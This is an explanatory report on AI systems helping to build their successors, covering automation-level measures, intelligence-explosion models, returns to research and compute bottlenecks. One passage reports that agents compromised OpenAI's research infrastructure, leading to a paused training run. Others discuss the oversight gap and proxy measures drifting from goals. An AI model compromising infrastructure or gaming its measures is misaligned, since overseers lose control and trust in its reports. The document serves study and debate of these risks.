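# Measurement and review in AI-assisted development of AI systems

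## How AI systems help build their successors, and how the work is measured and reviewed

Companies that develop AI systems now use those systems to develop the next ones. AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). It also monitors training runs, answers engineers' technical questions and drafts write-ups of experiments. Using AI to do parts of AI development, from single tasks to whole projects, is called AI research automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety and security research as part of AI development, along with research that makes models more capable.

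A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, goes through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next fragment. Engineers track the prediction error, called the loss, as it falls. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model works as an agent when developers give it tools, such as a command line, and let it take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one.

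Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. SWE-bench is a standard benchmark for software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and its fix has to pass the project's own tests. Code can pass those tests and still be hard to maintain, or wrong in a case the tests don't cover. The score is therefore a proxy measure, which means it stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Loss and reward scores are proxy measures too.

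### One improvement on its way into a model

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs task by task. The tasks fall into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. To see how the tasks connect, suppose a researcher suspects that the pretraining text contains too many badly written web pages, and that a stricter filter would produce a better model.

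Somebody first has to decide that the filter deserves computing time ahead of rival ideas, and agents do little of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output when sorted by Epoch AI's phases, and that people still set the research priorities. The ideas also come mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification.

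At the design stage, researchers turn the hunch into a plan by deciding what counts as a bad page, which small models to train, and what result would count as success. Agents can do much of this once someone has set the target. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on its model Claude worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models,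 so the 97% score was a weaker guide to performance at that scale than it suggests.

In the build phase, the filter is written as code, which produces a dataset. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before a change merges, it normally goes through automated tests, which it must pass, and code review, in which someone other than the author, traditionally a colleague, reads it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. The company estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

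Agents are much less dependable at some kinds of building than the share of code they write implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel to its September account, reports that agents working unaided succeeded 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The rate was 43% for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests, according to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The weakness at building environments is especially important because a mistake in an environment can make every score it produces wrong.

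The team then trains one small model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, and may repeat the comparison at a larger size. Somebody has to start these runs, watch them and recover them when hardware or software fails. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring tasks that researchers gave them but only 35% of the launches. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimated that a person would have needed two to three days.

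At the analysis stage, the filter usually advances only if the model trained on filtered text has a lower loss and higher benchmark scores. The decision still takes some judgement, because a small difference may be noise and a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents completed 58% of analytical assignments and 69% of communication tasks, such as writing up findings. OpenAI's researchers also found that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took substantial correction. All these rates describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that this choice changes as models improve. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on work that nobody has yet thought of delegating.

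The write-up goes to the people who decide whether to use the filter in the core training run, the large, expensive run that produces the actual model. During reinforcement learning in that run, the model makes far more attempts at practice tasks than anyone could read, and the reward score determines which behaviour training strengthens. People can still stop the process, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

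Before release, the developer tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and its managers decide whether to deploy it. Sometimes an independent assessor examines the models, the data or the company's claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

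Developers often use new models internally before releasing them to the public, so a model that the filter helped produce can already be writing the next filter and the next set of tests.

### How much of the work AI does

Epoch AI attached a scale to its list of tasks, so that anyone could rate how far AI automates each one.

| Level | Name | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
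| 1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
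| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and points out that a list based on human work could miss the important work if AI systems came to do research differently. For instance, a memo summarising the key results may be unnecessary between agents.

Anthropic adopted the scale for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the results. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90%, including the 26% it led. None of the work measured was at level 5.

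"Leads" describes who does the task. A person still supervises and approves the work, but as Bodkin and colleagues observe, the definition does not require that person to understand what they approve. The share of tasks at level 4 or above rises steeply, but it may grow much faster than the underlying ability, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time.

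The share of work that AI does, researcher uplift and the overall speed-up are different measures. The share is a proportion of tasks, or of code. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's useful output. The overall speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of a developer's progress, counting compute (the processing power that experiments consume) as well as labour. A 26% share therefore does not imply that research goes 26% faster, or any particular amount faster.

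AI can do all of a researcher's coding without doubling the researcher's output. A researcher might spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If agents take over all the coding and it takes no time, the same week's work fits into 24 hours, and the uplift is 40/24, or about 1.7. If the extra experiments then have to wait for the same processors, the developer's progress speeds up by a factor of less than 1.7.

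The share can also rise because AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no one was going to spend four years on them. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers' productivity probably less than doubles even where AI writes 90% of the code, partly because a lot of the code that AI makes easy to produce has very little value.

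Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate of uplift from AI was about fourfold, which the company thought somewhat too high. According to the website Globaia's summary, METR estimated that in October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The figures are not directly comparable because their dates and methods differ, but using the share of code written by Claude as a proxy for the speed-up in model improvement would be very misleading.

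### An old idea and two open questions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Developers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building better successors, which build better successors in turn. The present loop began with systems that, unlike Good's machine, are very good at some research tasks and unreliable at others, with people doing the rest.

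Two questions remain. The first is how much automating AI research speeds up progress in AI and other technologies. The second is whether the measures and reviews that guide the work keep repeated optimisation aimed at what people want. This second question includes what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets.

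Four views compete over the answers:

- Each generation of AI speeds up the next, because better systems do more and better research, and the gains compound.
- Compute, experiments and real-world testing set the pace, so cheaper research labour runs into limits that it cannot remove.
- Repeated optimisation drifts from the goal, because a proxy measure tends to part from what it stands for once people use it as a target, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.
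- AI can strengthen checking as fast as building, since the systems that write code and run experiments can also review code, monitor agents and look for faults in the tests.

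## The view that each generation speeds up the next

Most technologies become harder to improve as they get better, because people tend to find the easy improvements first. Those who expect AI progress to accelerate accept that this is also true of AI. But they argue that a better AI system, unlike a better crop or engine, can also do more of the research that leads to the next one. If the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty, each improvement will come sooner than the last.

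Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered what might happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research and the stock of computer chips then stopped growing. All further progress would have to come from software, by which they mean training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. They expected research effort to jump soon after full automation, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In early 2025, the computers that trained a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They gave a 30% to 60% probability that progress would then keep accelerating if nobody stepped in to slow it, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

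Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that AI researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. They say Claude is already good at the routine work, so progress could compound even if it never learned to choose research problems well, since each researcher would be directing far more work than before. Favaro and Clark also think models may eventually gain good judgement, just as they eventually became able to explain jokes.

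### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson illustrate their argument with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four systems write in four and a half months. Progress then slows down even though the number of systems keeps growing.

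If the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish them in a month and a half. If the requirement keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Improvements get harder to find in both versions. Doublings get faster if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slower if it grows by more, because the workforce doubles each time.

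The same reasoning works for continuous progress. Let A be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling A helps research as much as doubling the number of automated researchers would. Let K be cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort so far, added up over time. Assume that the two are related by a power law:

A = K^r

The exponent r is called the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research doubles, software quality doubles r times, so if r is 2, doubling the research would quadruple the quality.

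To double A, K has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the research also goes twice as fast, because A has doubled. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

When r is 1, this ratio is 1 and the doublings come at equal intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is 1.2, the ratio is about 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. When r is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% more time.

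These differences add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, as in Eth and Davidson's illustration. If r is 1.2, the first six doublings take about four and a half months and the next six take half as long. Taken literally, the formula then gives infinitely many doublings in just over nine months. If r is 0.8, the first six doublings take nearly ten months and the next six more than two years.

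The doubling can't continue forever, because r has to fall towards zero as software approaches the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably a long way off. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, whereas training the largest models of early 2025 took close to 10²⁶. That would leave a lot of room for AI to learn more efficiently.

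Developers also have to train each new generation, which can take months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and every later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. This leaves less of each gain for making the models better, so progress accelerates more slowly.

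Progress could be fast at first even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson say this is roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems when they wrote, including gains from more and better hardware.

### Estimates of the returns to research

People have done software research for decades, so it's possible to estimate r from how many times software quality has doubled for each doubling of human effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. The researchers converted those improvements into equivalent amounts of computing, and measured research effort by the number of tests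 that developers ran on proposed changes.

The researchers had much less data for the other four fields. They had only an average rate of improvement over several years to compare with the number of people publishing relevant papers. As they acknowledge in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, this amounts to a single data point for each field. Ho and Whitfill (2025) later made a similar estimate for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focused on how quickly language models become cheaper to run.

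| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
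| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software with a fixed stock of chips | None given | 0.5 to 2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values well below it. Chess has one of the lowest estimates, and Epoch AI gives it the most weight because it is the best-measured field. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision, despite its poor data, because it relies on deep learning, as current AI systems do. The chess programs in the study did not use deep learning, so chess is less similar to AI research.

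Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The argument depends on AI needing less computing to run, so that the same chips can support more automated researchers. The computer vision figure instead measures how much computing it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs.

Research effort is hard to count, too. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of papers on language would miss some of the research behind them. A count of staff at AI companies would miss academics. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than company research. If so, including it would raise the estimates of r.

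The simplest method, dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort, is biased in the other direction. Erdil and colleagues found that it probably overstates the returns by a lot for chess. Tadepalli's 1.07 is such a ratio (0.92 for yearly growth in efficiency over 0.86 for growth in research staff, both on a logarithmic scale), so it may be too high for the same reason. Eth and Davidson's range depends heavily on judgement. They began with historical estimates and raised them to allow for improvements that efficiency figures leave out, to reach a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then cut this to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments. Under one assumption about how much that supply mattered, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1.

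Past progress may not even have come mainly from researchers discovering better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises the possibility that most of it came from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a few changes that help more as models get larger. If so, the historical record is a weak guide to what a million automated researchers could discover on a fixed set of chips.

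The power law is an assumption. Economists developed this kind of model for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but here it is applied to research effort that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Eth and Davidson think the power law is more plausible than the main alternatives, but they also name it as one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

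### Better researchers and more researchers

The formula treats a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Taken literally, this leads to the implausible conclusion, pointed out by Tadepalli, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1. With gains in efficiency alone, research would be held up by the tasks that people still have to do, and with gains in capability alone, the same computing power would have to cover more and more tasks.

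Tadepalli estimated the returns on capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Combining the growth of this horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Returns on capability therefore look well above the threshold, although the range is wide, and returns on efficiency, at 1.07, are almost exactly at it.

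When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion. The inputs are noisy and come from past AI development, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The simulation is more useful for showing that the speed of efficiency progress is the unknown that matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably by publishing how quickly their models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

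### The loop before full automation

The derivation above assumes that AI does all the research, so that doubling software quality doubles research effort. While people still do part of the work, doubling quality raises research effort by less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly calculated whether the present loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

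One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and assumes that r, the return on research effort, is 1. The loop then sustains itself only if research effort grows at least as fast as algorithmic efficiency. On past trends, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 ECI points, so research effort has to grow by about 15% for each point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

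Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point has actually raised productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI multiplied productivity by four between the two releases, in line with the median estimate of Anthropic's own staff, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. Fourfold is very likely too high, so the true increase per point was probably less than 9%.

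At 9% a point, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises research effort by only about half, and r would have to be about 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate on its own. By that standard, the loop was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising, so a recent point could have been worth 15%.

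### Evidence from research tasks at Anthropic

How close the loop is to full automation depends on which parts of research AI can do, and Anthropic has published several tests of this. In one of them, which Anthropic runs each time it releases a model, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

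This is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code towards a fixed target, but it is a poor measure of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models. The speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so the company warns against reading it that way. The human comparison also covers at most a day's work.

Gains in real training runs can be far smaller. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. That operation became 23% faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. This is an instance of the loop, since Gemini helped speed up its own training, but a single 1% saving would do little to speed up the next generation. The view holds only if a great many such savings keep coming as the easy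 ones run out.

Anthropic also measured how often Claude succeeded in its employees' coding sessions, including on the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The success rate on those problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction.

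The 76% may be too high. A Claude judge may miss the same mistakes that a Claude worker makes, and an engineer who corrects nothing may have failed to notice an error. The 50-point increase is harder to dismiss, since a constant bias in the judge wouldn't produce it, but part of it could come from changes in what employees asked Claude to do.

The test most relevant to research judgement used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5,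 the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

It's much easier to improve on a decision that is known to be a mistake. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both sets of moments are typical of their kind, the best model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if researchers chose badly at roughly two-thirds of such moments, which seems unlikely for skilled staff. The test therefore shows that newer models do better than older ones on the same hard cases, which is the improvement Favaro and Clark's argument depends on, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A researcher about to go wrong could also benefit from a second opinion that is right 64% of the time in such cases, if there were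 a way to recognise those moments as they happened.

### Chips, energy and the wider economy

Developers keep buying more and better chips, although holding their number fixed makes the argument easier to analyse. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider two further feedback loops that involve hardware. AI could do the research and design that lead to better chips, and with robots it could build more chips and chip factories.

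They expect higher returns for chip design than for software. In recent years, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research. Human thinking accounts for only part of that spending, so they lower the figure to about 3. They then double it because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies, and reduce it to about 4 because improvements get harder to find. They lower it again, by an unstated amount, in deference to experts who think current chip technology is nearing its physical limits. They still consider r to be comfortably above 1.

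Chip production starts with an r of about 1 almost by definition, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots would raise r, unless raw materials became scarce faster than technology could compensate. Davidson and colleagues see a precedent in human history, where more people meant more farmers and more people to invent better ways of farming. World population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only about 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

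Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that, without regulation and other human obstacles, the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself is 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. When loops operate together, their values of r add up. Software with an r of 0.8 would slow down on its own, but an extra 0.3 from better chips would bring the total above 1. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three. These numbers are judgements from what they call a rough research note. The loops could also all fail for the same reason, for instance if extra intelligence turned out not to help much with research.

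One gain in the chip-design loop is more computing per unit of electricity, and robots that could build chip factories could presumably build power stations too. The hardware loops would be slower than the software loop, because the factories and power supply have to be built before the extra computing is available.

Revenue can create a feedback loop even without robots. A more capable model earns its developer more money, which pays for the chips and data to build a better one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines loops of this kind with the benefits that discoveries in one research field bring to another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning unlimited growth in the simulation, within six years.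 Very little automation outside software was enough because progress in each sector also helped the others.

Anthropic expects systems that can do AI research to be good at other sciences too, since many of the same skills apply. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure that the acceleration would spread. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy depends on. AI could improve very quickly at work that is easy to check, including software and much of mathematics, while improving at an ordinary pace elsewhere. Each generation would still speed up the next, because that requires only the narrow capabilities. But a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could quickly make AI better at everything else.

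Favaro and Clark themselves expect the benefits outside computing to arrive at very different speeds. AI might help researchers run more productive clinical trials, but no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed.

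## The view that compute, experiments and real-world testing set the pace

Research takes more than thinking. A researcher with a new training method needs processors to test it on, and a company with a new drug needs patients who will take it long enough to show whether it works. People who expect slower progress can accept that AI will do most of the thinking, but they argue that the other steps will then set the pace.

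A rule from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much a slow step matters. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that processors can share. Suppose AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half the work 10 times as fast, the whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. If it makes that half 100 times as fast, the whole goes about 1.98 times as fast. The overall speedup can never exceed 2 times, because the other half still takes as long as before. To make the whole 10 times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

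New slow steps can also appear as old ones disappear. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had become the bottleneck on what the company's agents could achieve. By August 2026, agents were working six interactive hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

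Amdahl's law assumes that the work always needs the same steps in the same proportions, but researchers can change the proportions. If thinking becomes very fast, they can do more of it before each experiment and skip experiments that are unlikely to teach them much.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 post for Epoch AI that if AI research needs both labour and experiments, and neither is much use without the other, better software can accelerate research only until compute runs short.

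The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If it is near zero, the scarcer input limits how fast research can progress.

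The standard formula for research effort, with labour L and compute K given equal weight, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. The table shows how much faster research would go if compute stayed fixed while labour grew.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
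| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. Tom Davidson used a value of about 0.83 to illustrate the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast as it was then.

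Even with a ceiling of 30, a year's worth of progress could take as little as 12 days or so. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration on fixed compute, but only an elasticity well below 1 rules out a large speed-up. Getting near the ceiling would take an enormous amount of labour, though. With an elasticity of 0.83, a million times the labour would make research about 24 times as fast.

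### An attempt to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They showed that if it is above 1, acceleration depends on the returns to research, as in the previous section. If it is below 1, explosive growth on fixed compute would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

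Their dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated each company's headcount, average pay, research compute and the cost of renting its processors. They looked at how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to pay. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

The second version of the calculation allows for the growing size of frontier models, because an experiment large enough to be informative in 2018 might reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model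 does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite answers because they interpret the same trend differently. Over the period, pay became a smaller share of what companies spent on research. The first version uses the price of compute, which fell relative to pay, so companies were shifting their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace researchers. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than pay because training runs grew so quickly. On that measure, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

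One reason to prefer the second version is that allowing for the size of training runs made a huge difference to the estimate, when it should have made little if raw compute were the right measure. But the first version has better data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. For the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

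The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it falls on the other side of the threshold for an explosion to be plausible. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all these checks, but that is little reassurance if the assumption about research compute is wrong. With only four companies and rough data, the study gives little reason to be confident in either answer.

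### Smaller experiments and more chips

A company can work around a shortage of compute if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a company that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. A fixed ability to predict large results from small ones doesn't change their conditions for an intelligence explosion, because people already have it. But if AI became steadily better than people at making these predictions, compute would limit progress less over time.

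Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, who reviewed past improvements to AI algorithms and ran some small tests. They found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances, and could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. Human researchers made all those advances, so better researchers might have found some of them with less compute, but there is no direct evidence of how much less.

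*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software progress alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

Developers are also buying more chips, and AI may help to design better ones. In the formula above, doubling compute doubles the ceiling. But if near-frontier experiments matter most, a company that doubles both its research compute and the size of its training runs can run no more of these experiments than before. Automated researchers need chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute for running AI systems, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, and a company with a limited supply has to divide it among them.

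In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. The rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues implied a much smaller shortfall, of a little under twofold. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

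### From a capable model to a changed industry

Even if AI companies get past their own bottlenecks, the rest of the economy may not speed up with them. The best-known argument for this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually because people and institutions took time to change.

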